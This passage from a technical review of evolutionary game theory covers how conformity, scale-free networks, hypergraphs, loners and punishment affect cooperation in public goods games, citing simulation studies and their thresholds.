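Straight borders between cooperators and defectors can also keep a population from reaching full cooperation or full defection. Majority copying with coin flips for ties is the standard model of a magnet cooled suddenly to absolute zero. Barros, Krapivsky and Redner (2009) calculated in *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets* that this model, on a large square grid with joined edges, freezes into straight stripes with probability 0.339. The stripes last because nobody on their borders has a reason to change. In their simulations, the pattern after 200 steps predicted the final outcome more than 99.8% of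 the time.

In *Majority Rule Dynamics in Finite Dimensions*, Chen and Redner let a whole group adopt its majority strategy at once, which makes straight borders unstable. All their runs became uniform, but about a third passed through stripes first. In one run on a grid of 2,500 players, a clear stripe had formed by step 100, but the grid took 1,850 steps to become uniform. If a simulation of conformists stops too early, stripes can therefore look like a mixed phase. Small initial differences also had a large effect. On a grid of 625 players, a strategy that began with 54% of the players took over in 88% of the runs.

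### Conformists among payoff-driven players

Javarone and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, each permanently either payoff-driven or conformist. Payoff-driven players revise their strategies as in the standard model, while conformists follow the majority of their neighbours. The simulations varied the share of conformists from 0 to 1 and r from 3 to 6.

As the share of conformists rose, the upper threshold fell from about 5.5 to slightly below 4, and the mixed phase narrowed. It vanished at a share of about 80%. The lower threshold moved much less, and dropped below 3.75 only when conformists made up more than 85%. The outcomes at three values of r show how differently the same players can affect cooperation:

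| r | No conformists | With conformists |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | mixed, with few cooperators | full defection prevails at shares of 20–70%; either ordered state from 80% |
| 4.0 | mixed | full cooperation from about 80%; either ordered state from 92% |
| 5.25 | mixed, with few defectors | full cooperation even at low shares; either ordered state from 93% |

At r = 3.75 with 90% conformists, the population was bistable. About half of the runs ended in full cooperation and the other half in full defection.

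These thresholds are approximate because the map of outcomes used 11 values of r and 50 runs per setting, but the disappearance of the mixed phase is a much larger effect than that uncertainty. In Javarone and Battiston's simulations, about 3% payoff-driven players sustained a mixed phase among coin-flippers, whereas even 20% is too few among conformists. Conformists straighten borders and eliminate stragglers, while coin-flippers leave borders ragged.

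### Why payoffs still choose the winner

Conformists alone favor neither cooperation nor defection, so any advantage for one strategy has to come from the payoff-driven players. Szolnoki and Perc explained how this happens in the prisoner's dilemma. When most players are conformists, the borders between cooperators and defectors are straight except for occasional steps, where a row of cooperators ends and a defector occupies the next site in that row. Conformists at a step have equal numbers of cooperating and defecting neighbors, so they choose a strategy at random. The step therefore moves randomly along the border until it reaches a payoff-driven player, whose choice depends on whether cooperators or defectors earn more there.

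The same argument works for the public goods game. With payoffs summed over five groups, the players around a step earn:

- 2r for the defector in the notch
- 4r − 5 for the cooperator behind the notch
- 3r − 5 for the cooperator at the end of the row
- r for the defector in front of that cooperator

At r = 4 the payoffs are 11 for the cooperator behind the notch, 8 for the defector in the notch, 7 for the cooperator at the end of the row and 4 for the defector in front. When a player picks a neighbour to compare itself with at K = 0.5, the defector in the notch almost certainly copies the cooperator behind it, and copies the cooperator at the end of the row with probability 12%. The cooperator at the end copies the defector in the notch with probability 88% and almost never copies the defector in front. Cooperators gain on balance. At r = 3 defectors gain on balance, and at r = 10/3 ≈ 3.33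 neither side does.

In simulations where conformists make up 90% or more of the population, the switch comes higher than estimated, between 3.6 and 3.78. The random start probably explains part of the difference, because defectors spread first and leave only islands of cooperators. Surface tension works against small islands, so they need more help from payoffs than a long border does. The estimate is also rough in the prisoner's dilemma, where it puts the limit for cooperators at a temptation to defect of 1.25 times the reward for mutual cooperation. In the simulations, cooperators dominated up to about 1.5, whereas without conformists they died out above 1.037.

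The small size of cooperator colonies may also explain why conformists help defectors near the lower threshold. At r = 3.75, the population without conformists is barely inside the mixed phase, and its cooperators live in scattered colonies. Conformists wear down the corners of these colonies before payoffs can make the colonies grow. At r = 4 or above, the surviving colonies are larger, earn more, and have straighter borders that protect them.

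When nearly everyone conforms, payoff-driven players are too rare to determine the outcome on a grid of 10,000 players, and either strategy can win. Javarone and colleagues compared grid sizes for conformist shares of 0, 30% and 60%, but not for shares this high. The range where either strategy can win would probably shrink on a much larger grid, because the last large domains would take far longer to merge, giving payoffs more time to affect the outcome.

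### Staying with the group

A weaker kind of conformity helps cooperators even near the lower threshold. In *Wisdom of groups promotes cooperation in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Wang and Perc, 2012), players still copy by payoff under the Fermi rule, but they are less likely to copy when more of their neighbours share their strategy. The model multiplies the usual copying probability by the fraction of neighbours with a different strategy, raised to a power α. With α = 4, a player whose strategy differs from that of one neighbour in four is 256 times less likely to copy than usual, while a player who differs from all four copies with the usual probability.

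In the public goods game on grids with sides of 400 to 1,200 players, a higher α lowered both thresholds and narrowed the mixed phase. The lone defector again shows why. At r = 5 it earns 20 and its neighbours earn 18. In the standard game, a neighbour is about 55 times as likely to copy the defector as the defector is to copy a neighbour. With α = 4, all four neighbours hesitate but the defector does not, so the defector is almost five times as likely to copy a neighbour as a neighbour is to copy the defector.

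This rule never makes a player adopt the majority strategy against its payoff interest, except through noise. A colony of payoff-driven cooperators therefore does not dissolve merely because defectors surround it, which may be why the lower threshold falls here but not at moderate shares of true conformists. The rule also slows every player down, so simulations take longer, and some runs needed 10 million steps to settle.

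### Ignoring small payoff gaps

In *Strategy revision phase with payoff threshold in the public goods game*, Javarone and Singh (2024) place 10,000 players on a grid and make conformity depend on the size of the payoff gap. When the gap is smaller than a limit ε, ordinary players flip a coin, and conformists adopt the majority strategy in the group of five centred on themselves. When the gap is larger, both types use the Fermi rule with a noise of 0.5.

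Javarone and Singh chose ε separately for each r. They measured the average payoff gap in the standard game over the first 1,000 steps and used either that average or the average plus one standard deviation. The effects below are for the smaller limit:

| r | ε, average gap | ε, average plus one standard deviation | Ordinary players | Conformists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 0.32 | 1.21 | less cooperation | more cooperation |
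| 4.25 | 1.83 | 3.47 | less cooperation | more cooperation |
| 5.00 | 0.92 | 2.33 | hardly any change | more cooperation |

The larger limit generally reduced cooperation among ordinary players further, most of all at r = 4.5. Conformists still cooperated more than ordinary players, but the larger limit narrowed the gap, especially at intermediate r.

Much of this follows from the payoffs on the grid. A cooperator's lead over a neighbouring defector is always n·r/5 − 5, where n is a whole number. At r = 5 every lead is a whole number, so a limit of 0.92 removes only exact ties. Ordinary players still play the standard game, which is why the limit has so little effect on them.

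At r = 4.25, Javarone and Singh found that cooperation drops sharply once ε passes 1.8. This is exactly the lead of a cooperator at the corner of a large square block over the defector next to it (8 × 4.25/5 − 5 = 1.8). When ε passes this value, the probability that the corner cooperator copies that defector jumps from 3% to 50%, and blocks break up from their corners. A conformist at the corner stays a cooperator because it and its two cooperating neighbours make up three of the five players it counts. The average gap of 1.83 is just above 1.8, so a slightly smaller ε could have produced a noticeably milder result at r = 4.25.

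Other models let payoffs limit conformity. Quan, Dong and Wang (2022), in *Rational conformity behavior in social learning promotes cooperation*, report that a payoff threshold in the conformity rule helps contain defectors with exceptionally high payoffs. In a 2019 model by Fang and colleagues, conformists who followed the majority only when a payoff condition was met kept many small clusters of cooperators alive.

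### Rings, shortcuts and hubs

Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, give every player some of both motives. A player picks a random neighbour and copies it with probability

w·(payoff lead of the neighbour, scaled to at most 1) + (1 − w)·(share of the player's own group that uses the neighbour's strategy).

The first term is zero if the neighbour earns less. Each player has a fixed weight w, which varies between players. The simulations drew these weights from one of three distributions, with an average weight on the group of about 9%, 50% or 91%, and compared the resulting populations with one whose players consider only payoffs.

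The populations had 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, and everybody revised at the same time. On the ring, players stand in a circle and link to the two nearest players on each side. The small-world network is a ring with 5% of its links moved to random players. The scale-free network has a few hubs with very many links and a large majority of players with few. Each figure below is the average final share of cooperators over 300 runs:

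| Network | r | Payoffs only | Weak conformity (9%) | Even (50%) | Strong (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 70% | 81% | 87% | 100% |
| Ring | 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small-world | 3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Small-world | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Scale-free | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Scale-free | 3 | 70% | 68% | 33% | 43% |
| Scale-free | 4 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 49% |
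| Scale-free | 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 54% |

On the ring at r = 4, about 2% of players remained defectors when imitation depended on payoffs alone. Manfredi and colleagues show that a lone defector there earns more than its neighbours when r is below 12.5, and a pair of defectors does when r is below 6.25, so neither ever copies a cooperator at the values they tested. With conformity, defectors can switch even though they earn more. Four of the five players in a lone defector's group cooperate, so even with a 9% weight on the group it switches in about 7% of its revisions, and the last defectors disappear.

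On the small-world network, conformity barely changed the averages, but it made nearly uniform populations completely uniform. Strong conformity occasionally reversed the outcome, producing full cooperation in about 3% of runs at r = 3 and full defection in about 1% at r = 4.

On the scale-free network, every run with conformity ended in full cooperation or full defection, so the average level of cooperation is the fraction of runs that cooperators won. At r = 4, this fraction fell from 100% to about half as conformity became strong. At r = 2, where payoffs alone always led to defection, strong conformity let cooperators win some runs. Strong conformity left payoffs with little influence, and the two outcomes were closer to equally likely at every r from 3 upwards.

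Hubs that respond only to payoffs usually help cooperators, because they earn a lot and rarely copy anyone. But a conformist hub follows its many neighbours even though they earn less. Peña and colleagues traced this process in a prisoner's dilemma on a scale-free network of 10,000 players, where one imitation in ten was conformist. The most connected player began as a cooperator. Many of its neighbours switched to defection in the first steps, and the hub followed them around step 100. Cooperators soon disappeared from its neighbourhood.

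The effect of conformists on cooperation depends on how payoffs are calculated and on which players conform. Szolnoki and Perc found little or no benefit from conformists on scale-free networks when payoffs grew with a player's number of links, but a clear benefit when they divided each player's payoff by that number. In a follow-up, *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016), they chose the conformists by rank. Cooperation did best when low-ranked players conformed and the leaders did not.

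### Why the studies agree on order but not on which order

The conformity rules differ a good deal. The table gives the probability that a player with four neighbours changes strategy when only the conformist part of each rule acts, with the voter model for comparison:

| Neighbours with the other strategy | Voter model | Majority with coin flips | Peña and colleagues | Manfredi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
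| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 38% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

All three conformity rules give a small minority less influence than it would have in the voter model, and in a well-mixed population all three produce a growth rate proportional to x(1 − x)(2x − 1). Each rule therefore eliminates small pockets of either strategy, including the pockets of the rarer strategy that sustain a mixed phase.

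Which strategy wins depends largely on which is ahead when the pockets disappear. Conformity locks in defection if it acts during the cooperators' early decline, as with the hub that stopped cooperating at step 100. Once cooperators hold solid blocks, conformity protects them. Peña and colleagues found that on scale-free networks, starting with 45% rather than 55% cooperators could lead to a very different outcome, while on rings conformity favoured cooperators even when they began as the minority.

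The results of Manfredi and colleagues are harder to compare with those from the square grid because their payoff rule never lets a player copy someone who earns less. In their model, only the conformist term can produce such moves. Some of the order they attribute to conformity might therefore appear with any rule that occasionally makes a high-earning defector switch, as ordinary noise does on the square grid.

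Populations are more likely to become uniform by chance when they are small and the simulation runs for a long time. Manfredi and colleagues followed 1,000 players for up to 10 million rounds, using a rule that always leaves some chance of copying a minority strategy, so some of their populations may have become uniform this way. Javarone and colleagues used ten times as many players, which makes chance uniformity less likely but does not rule it out near a threshold.

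The timing of revisions could also matter. If cooperators occupy the white squares of a chessboard and defectors the black, and all players copy the majority at once, every player switches at every step forever. If they revise one at a time, the first switch breaks the pattern. The rule of Manfredi and colleagues is random enough to avoid this endless switching, but simultaneous revision has changed results before. Yang and Tian (2018), in *Enhancement of cooperation through conformity-driven reproductive ability*, cite a case on the square grid in which the same modification promoted cooperation when everyone revised together and inhibited it when players took turns. In their own model, letting players copy majority strategies more readily greatly increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

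## Networks with hubs and overlapping groups

On a grid, every player belongs to the same number of groups. Real contact networks are far more unequal, and the usual model for them is the scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many neighbours. If each player still forms a group with all its neighbours, a player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups, so hubs play far more games than other players, in groups of very different sizes. Cooperators can then survive, and even take over, at a much smaller r than on a grid, but mainly when players compare total income.

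### Paying per game or per player

An unequal network raises a question that does not come up on a grid, namely how much a cooperator with many groups pays. Santos, Santos and Pacheco compared two answers in *Nature* in 2008. One of the three, Santos (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations*, covers the same experiments in more detail:

- With a fixed cost per game, a cooperator pays 1 into every group, or k + 1 in total.
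- With a fixed cost per player, a cooperator pays 1 in total and splits it equally, so each group gets 1/(k + 1).

The review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) links the first scheme to costs that add up, such as taxes, and the second to a limited resource that a player divides. On a regular network, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the choice of scheme only rescales all payoffs.

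Santos simulated 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, half of them cooperators at the start. Everyone revised at once, copying a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to the lead. Since group sizes varied, r/G here means r divided by the average group size of five. On a ring and on a random network with equal numbers of neighbours, cooperators appeared from r/G ≈ 0.7. On scale-free networks, the answer depended on the cost scheme and on which groups counted towards a player's payoff:

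| Cost scheme | Groups that count | Cooperators appear from r/G of about | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per game | own group only | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Per game | all | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Per player | own group only | 0.4 | 2 |
| Per player | neighbours' groups only | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Per player | all | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The first row shows that unequal group sizes alone give cooperators no advantage. They gain when hubs also play more games, and gain more when contributions vary as well.

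The last row is striking because contributing is a clear loss at r = 1.25. A cooperator contributes 1 in total and gets back from this the average of r/G over its groups. The smallest group in these networks has three members, so nobody gets back more than 0.42. Perc and colleagues, who put the onset at 0.3, add that under the per-player scheme cooperators take over completely at values of r too low for them to appear at all on regular networks. Full cooperation therefore starts below r = 3.5, compared with 5.49 on the grid under the Fermi rule.

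Populations of 500 and 5,000 gave nearly the same curves. But cooperation fell as the average number of neighbours per player rose towards 70, because groups grew and the network became less unequal.

### A star with nine leaves

A star is the simplest network with a hub. In a star with nine leaves, players whose only neighbour is the hub, the hub belongs to ten groups: its own group of ten and a pair with each leaf. Suppose r = 1.5 and each cooperator pays a fixed total cost of 1. A cooperating hub pays 0.1 into each of its groups, while a cooperating leaf pays 0.5 into its own pair and 0.5 into the hub's group. Everyone faces a dilemma, since a cooperating hub gets back only 0.69 of its payment and a cooperating leaf only 0.45.

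Each cooperating leaf adds 0.45 to the hub's payoff, whatever the hub does. What the hub earns therefore depends on how many leaves have copied it:

| Leaves that have copied the hub | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 2.70 |
| 6 | 2.39 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 3.74 | 0 |

A defecting hub surrounded by cooperators earns more than a cooperating hub ever can. But its cooperating leaves earn only 0.05 each, so they copy it, and each leaf that does so lowers the hub's payoff by 0.45. A cooperating hub's payoff rises by the same amount with each leaf that copies it. Defecting leaves start to copy a cooperating hub once it has two cooperating leaves, because the hub then earns 0.59 while they earn 0.24.

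With a fixed cost per game, the feedback remains, but the cooperating hub now contributes 10 in total. It earns more than the defecting leaves only once six of the nine leaves cooperate. This largely explains why the per-player scheme lowers the threshold so much more.

A single star with a defecting hub ends in full defection. In a larger network, a defecting hub loses income as its leaves copy it, so a neighbouring cooperating hub can come to earn more and be copied instead. Suppose two hubs, each with eight leaves, are joined, and everyone cooperates except the first hub. Both hubs belong to each other's groups and receive the same from those two pots, so apart from costs, their incomes differ only in what they receive from their own leaves' pots. These pots give the defecting hub 3.0 and the cooperating hub 2.6 after its costs. The defecting hub earns only 0.4 more than the other hub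 but over 4 more than its own leaves, so its leaves are more likely to copy it than the other hub is. Once two of the eight leaves have done so, its income from their pots drops to 2.25, less than the cooperating hub's 2.6.

In Santos's simulations of such double stars at r = 1.3, a population with one defecting hub returned to full cooperation in this way. A run on a full scale-free network at r = 1.7 was similar. The 17 best-connected players soon all cooperated and kept cooperating, while the others at first turned to defection and then mostly followed the hubs back to cooperation.

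Cooperation spreads much less easily from a lone cooperator. A lone cooperator on the hub of a star with ten players spreads only if r exceeds 2.5, because it earns only the return on its own contribution. If the leaves have further links, the threshold given by Santos's formula is greater than the size of the leaves' groups. The very low thresholds in the table probably depend on starting with many cooperators, some of whom already surround a cooperating hub.

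The mechanism needs hubs whose neighbours have few links. According to Perc and colleagues, cooperators lose their advantage when hubs link mainly to other hubs, and cooperation begins at a lower r when players with many links are connected to players with few. Making well-connected cooperators contribute more strongly harms cooperation, while giving well-connected players a larger share of each pot helps it. The mechanism also fails when hubs are conformists, since they follow their poorer neighbours.

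### Totals, averages and the price of a link

The main objection is that a hub looks successful largely because it plays so often. If the players on the star compare their average payoff per game, the hub divides its income by ten and a leaf divides by two. At r = 1.5, with eight leaves cooperating, a cooperating hub averages 0.33 and the last defecting leaf 0.345. With fewer cooperating leaves, the hub is further behind. Under averaging, a cooperating hub therefore never does better than a defecting leaf, but a defecting hub still out-earns every cooperating leaf.

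In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to give its partner a benefit. They average payoffs and use a different revision rule, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. Under these assumptions, selection never favours cooperation on a star, however large the benefit.

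Santos defends using total payoffs rather than averages because averaging treats everyone as equivalent, although some people interact more than others. On a regular network, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the choice only changes the effective noise.

But players may also have to pay to maintain links. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* adds a fee for taking part in two-player games, and the benefit of scale-free networks disappears. A fee would have the same effect on the star, because the hub pays it ten times and a leaf only twice. At r = 1.5, any fee above about 0.33 per game gives a cooperating hub a lower payoff than the defecting leaves, whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors among the leaves.

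Whether hubs help cooperation thus depends on how people judge the success of those they imitate. Hubs help when people compare total wealth and links cost little, but not when people compare success per interaction or income after the cost of keeping up many contacts.

### Groups that exist in their own right

In all these models, the network determines the groups. If Ann knows Ben and Cleo, the three form a group even if Ben and Cleo have never met. Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, object that it is unrealistic for unconnected players to affect each other's payoffs.

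Perc and colleagues give an example in which six people collaborate in four groups, and one person belongs to all four. In a network of these collaborations, that person has five neighbours. Forming a group from each person and their neighbours then produces six groups rather than the actual four, and one of the six contains everybody. This construction also puts people with many contacts in very large groups, whereas people tend to collaborate in groups of similar size however many collaborators they have.

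A hypergraph avoids the problem by recording groups directly. Its links, called hyperedges, can join any number of players instead of just two, and each hyperedge is one game. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) and later studies use an equivalent method, which represents players and groups as two kinds of node and links each player to its groups.

Perc and colleagues report that, on a network of scientific authors and their articles, cooperation was higher when the simulation kept the real groups than when it rebuilt them from links between authors. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) kept the group structure the same and varied only how many groups each player joined, using both cost schemes. Perc and colleagues conclude from it that group structure mattered more than the number of groups per player, and that the gain from scale-free networks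 shrinks. They also cite work by Peña and Rochat, who found that overlap between groups drives cooperation. Groups built from the links of a scale-free network overlap heavily, so the way they were built may explain part of the original effect.

### Thresholds and jumps on hypergraphs

In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) simulate the game on hypergraphs with the Fermi rule. Each contribution adds δ times as much to the pot as the one before it. With random mixing and groups of one size, growing returns (δ > 1) make both full cooperation and full defection stable over a range of r, as Hauert and McAvoy's rising multiplier did. For groups of three and δ = 1.5, the range is 1.33 to 3.

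Mixing group sizes produces something new if returns diminish in one size and grow in the other. Suppose nine games in ten are between two players, with the second contribution worth half the first, and the tenth is between three players, with each contribution worth 2.7 times the one before. Their equations then give this sequence as r rises:

1. Below 2.07 everybody defects.
2. From 2.07 the population settles at a mixture, and the share of cooperators climbs gradually.
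3. From 2.14 full cooperation is also stable, but a population already in the mixture stays there.
4. At 2.22 the mixture, by now 58% cooperators, disappears and the population jumps to full cooperation.

The same game therefore has both a gradual and an abrupt transition, and between 2.14 and 2.22 the population can end in either a mixed or an ordered state.

Llabrés and colleagues also placed 2,400 players on hypergraphs where each belonged on average to six pairs and two groups of three. When every player belonged to exactly six pairs and two groups of three, the results stayed close to those of random mixing. They attribute this to the copying rule and warn against generalizing it. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) does find a difference from random mixing on regular hypergraphs. In the linear game, the threshold equals the group size when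 players belong to very many groups and is lower when they belong to few.

On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation took hold at a smaller r than under random mixing, and some transitions became abrupt. When the initial 5% of cooperators were the best-connected players, full cooperation came at a much smaller r. When they were the least connected, it needed a larger r than under random mixing. The threshold also fell when the players in the most pairs were also in the most groups of three. Because the model adds up payoffs over all of a player's games, the objection about averaging applies to these gains too.

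### When behaviour changes the synergy factor

A fishery that many people overuse yields less for everyone, so r may depend on what players do. Wei and colleagues model this with 1,000 players in random groups of equal size, about seven groups per player. Each group is in a rich or a poor state, with r/G slightly higher in the rich one. After a player revises their strategy, each of their groups enters the rich state with a probability equal to its share of cooperators raised to the power α, and the poor state otherwise. With α = 2, a group of five with one defector has a 64% chance of being rich, and a pair with one defector has a 25% chance.

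In this model, a player considers copying the top earner in one of its groups, and payoffs are averages, so hubs cannot explain the results. Cooperators still survived below r/G = 1, and larger groups needed a smaller r/G than pairs did.

Raising α makes groups more sensitive to defection, which had opposite effects at the two ends of the mixed phase. Cooperators needed a larger r to survive, but once they did, their share rose faster and reached full cooperation within a narrower range of r. In groups of three, the outcome depended on the poor state:

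- At r/G = 0.775 in the poor state, cooperators could not survive there. A higher α led to full defection, unless the rich state was much better.
- At 0.875, cooperators survived even in the poor state, and a higher α increased cooperation.

Under the stricter rule, groups with defectors drop out of the rich state, so the remaining rich groups have a larger share of cooperators, who earn more. This helps only if there are enough rich groups. In one set of runs where cooperation collapsed, about 91% of the rich groups contained a defector, and these groups lost rich status faster than new rich groups could form.

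Zhang and colleagues derive the conditions for cooperation on any network when two-player games change with the players' behaviour. They find that such changes help cooperators in the donation game but not in the public goods game, so rewarding cooperation with a better environment does not always produce more of it. This does not contradict the results of Wei and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues assume, unlike in Wei's simulations, that payoffs only weakly influence whose strategy spreads.

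### Several networks at once, and links that change

People also play in separate settings, such as at work and in their neighbourhood. In *Determinants of public cooperation in multiplex networks*, Battiston, Perc and Latora (2017) gave 10,000 players four neighbours and a separate strategy on each of several networks, or layers. Players compared their total income over all layers but copied a neighbour's strategy only on the layer where they met.

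On a single layer, populations ended in full defection below r = 3.75. With ten identical layers, cooperators survived down to r = 2.35. With ten layers that shared no links, the threshold stayed at 3.75. On two layers, the benefit faded quickly once the overlap in links fell below about 25%. Overlap had no effect on the upper threshold, where defectors die out.

When the multiplication factor r was above 6 on one layer of a two-layer network and below 3.75 on the other, everyone cooperated on the first layer and defected on the second, even though players compared their total payoffs from both layers.

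Rewiring can also change the final phase. Perc and colleagues describe a model by Wu and colleagues in which players may leave groups dominated by defectors. Populations that started mixed could then reach full cooperation at a low r, but not if link changes were decoupled from strategy changes.

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, prove a related result for the prisoner's dilemma. Their players choose a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of each link adjusts almost at once to the average level of the two players it joins. Without random exploration, all players end up at the same level, whether the links adjust or are all equally strong. With equal links, the benefit of cooperation has no effect on that level, because everyone receives the same amount and it cancels out when players compare payoffs. With adjusting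 links, cooperators receive more, and the final level is much higher once the benefit exceeds about three times the cost. That level can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it need not be full cooperation.

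## A third choice: staying out, punishing or rewarding

So far every player has either paid into the pot or free-ridden on it. People can also refuse to take part, or spend their own money to fine free-riders or reward contributors. Adding one of these strategies sometimes lets the population reach full cooperation at a much lower r. In other cases the population cycles between strategies and never settles.

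### Loners and the cycle they start

Szabó and Hauert let players become loners, who take a small fixed income σ and stay out of the game. Only the participants share the pot, so if two of five players are loners, the other three divide it. A player left without any partner also gets σ. This income lies between the 0 that players earn when everybody defects and the r − 1 that they earn when everybody cooperates. The game then resembles rock-paper-scissors:

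1. Where most players cooperate, defectors earn more than cooperators and spread.
2. Where most participants defect, the pot pays less than σ, so loners spread.
3. Where most players are loners, the groups that still form are small. At r = 3, a cooperator with a single partner gets back 1.5 for the 1 it pays, so cooperating beats defecting and cooperators spread again.

*Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) gives the average payoffs when groups form at random. By its formulas, with r = 3 and groups of five, cooperators earn more than defectors once loners exceed 46% of the population. All three strategies earn the same at a balance point. Loners always earn σ, so everyone earns σ there, and participants do no better than if they had stayed out. Participants as a whole net r − 1 for each cooperator among them, so cooperators must make up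 a share σ/(r − 1) of the participants, which falls as r rises. With σ = 1, r = 3 and groups of five, the balance point is 27% cooperators, 27% defectors and 46% loners.

A large well-mixed population circles the balance point on a closed path, and the size of the swings depends on the starting mix. In some other cyclic games, the swings keep growing and each strategy's period of dominance lasts longer than the one before. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), the usual test for such growth does not apply to the loner game, because the relevant growth rates are zero near the all-loner state. They are probably zero because a rare participant almost never finds a partner and so earns σ like everyone else.

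### Loners on the square grid

Szabó and Hauert simulated the voluntary game on a square grid with σ = 1, using the same own-group payoffs and noise as in their compulsory game. The outcomes compare as follows:

| r | Compulsory game | With loners |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | full defection | only loners |
| 2 to 4.526 | full defection | all three strategies |
| 4.526 to 4.6005 | cooperators and defectors | all three strategies |
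| above 4.6005 | cooperators and defectors | cooperators and defectors |

The lower limit is 1 + σ, below which even members of an all-cooperator group earn less than loners. Above 4.6005, participants earn enough that nobody stays out.

Between the two limits, the cycle appears as moving fronts. Small patches of defectors spread into areas held by cooperators, loners replace the defectors, and cooperators then replace the loners. The share of cooperators varies little over this range, much less than the shares of the other two strategies. Just above r = 2, defectors become very rare, and cooperators and loners each hold about half of the grid, in patches whose size grows in proportion to 1/(r − 2).

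The coexistence of all three strategies depends on those few defectors. On a small grid with r slightly above 2, they can die out by chance, and cooperators, who earn more than loners, then take over. A large grid would keep all three strategies. Near the upper limit, loners may instead die out by chance. EvoLudo, a website with interactive tutorials on evolutionary games, describes the usual result as a mixture of cooperators and defectors, with substantially fewer cooperators than even a few loners would support. As r rises further, loners disappear before defectors do. Loners therefore prevent full defection but do not help the population reach full cooperation.

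### Copying only within one's own group

Bousseyroux and colleagues asked whether the endless circling stops if players compare themselves with fewer others. They split the players into two large groups. Each game draws players at random from both groups, but each player copies only members of its own group.

Depending on the starting mix, the strategy shares in each group could settle, circle on a closed path, or swing ever closer to a single strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. Both groups face the same payoffs, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes by the same factor in each, and so does the ratio of cooperators to loners. If the groups start with different ratios, their ratios will therefore always differ.

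With r = 4, σ = 1 and seven players per game, the strategy shares settled when one group began with 66% loners and the other with 55% cooperators. They did not settle when 80% of one group began as defectors, so a group heavily polarized towards one strategy can keep the cycle going.

Even when the shares settle, cooperation is no higher than before. The population as a whole has the same balance point as it does without the split, which at these values is about 19% cooperators, 37% defectors and 44% loners. Local imitation can stop the cycle, but it leads to a mixture rather than an ordered phase.

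### Fines that lower the threshold

A punisher pays into the pot like a cooperator and also pays to fine defectors. In most of the models below, each punisher in a group of five takes f/4 from every defector in it and pays c/4 to do so. A defector among four punishers therefore loses f.

Suppose that a share p of a large well-mixed population punishes. Defectors then lose f·p on average, and the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors grows from r/G − 1 to r/G − 1 + f·p. Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, conclude that selection favours cooperation when

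r > G(1 − f·p).

With G = 5 and f = 0.8, the threshold is 5 if nobody punishes, 3 if half the players do and 1 if everybody does. In later simulations, Hintze and Adami fixed the probability of punishing at five values from 0 to 1, and the measured thresholds matched the straight line through these three points.

The formula leaves out the cost of punishing. This is correct when defectors punish as often as cooperators do, because the cost then falls on both alike. If only cooperators punish, the threat of a fine grows and shrinks with cooperation itself. When every cooperator punishes and x is the share of cooperators, the gap becomes

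Δ = r/G − 1 + f·x − c(1 − x).

With a fine of f = 0.8 and a punishment cost of c = 0.2, a lone defector among cooperators pays the full fine and does worse than they do whenever r is above 1. A lone punisher bears the full cost of punishing and does worse than the defectors around it whenever r is below 6. Full cooperation and full defection are therefore both stable when r is between 1 and 6, and a population reaches full cooperation only if its fraction of cooperators, x, starts above 1.2 − r/5. This threshold is 60% at r = 3 and 40% at r = 4.

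The outcome therefore depends on how r reached its present value. If r rises slowly from a low value, and players only occasionally try the other strategy, the population stays in full defection until r = 6. If r falls slowly from a high value, the population keeps cooperating until r = 1. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Hintze and Adami compare it to supercooling, in which a liquid stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough crystal forms.

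The loop in their simulations was much narrower because the probability of punishing could evolve. With f = 0.8 and c = 0.2, cooperation collapsed at about r = 4.15 as r fell, while defection lasted well beyond that value as r rose. At r = 4, players cooperated about 70% of the time and punished only about 20%. Putting p = 0.2 into the formula gives a threshold of 4.2, close to the observed 4.15.

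Punishing did not become universal, because it no longer affects anyone's payoff once the defectors are gone. Its frequency then drifts at random. If it drifts low enough, the threshold rises above the current r and defectors return. Hintze and Adami therefore expect periods of cooperation and defection to alternate when r is near the threshold.

### Cooperators who leave the punishing to others

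Cooperators who never punish earn as much as punishers when there are no defectors, and more when there are some. Researchers call them second-order free-riders because they contribute to the pot but leave the punishing to others. In a well-mixed population of imitators, these cooperators displace the punishers, and defectors then displace the cooperators. Hintze and Adami's populations probably avoided this because mutations kept reintroducing punishers, which imitation alone cannot do.

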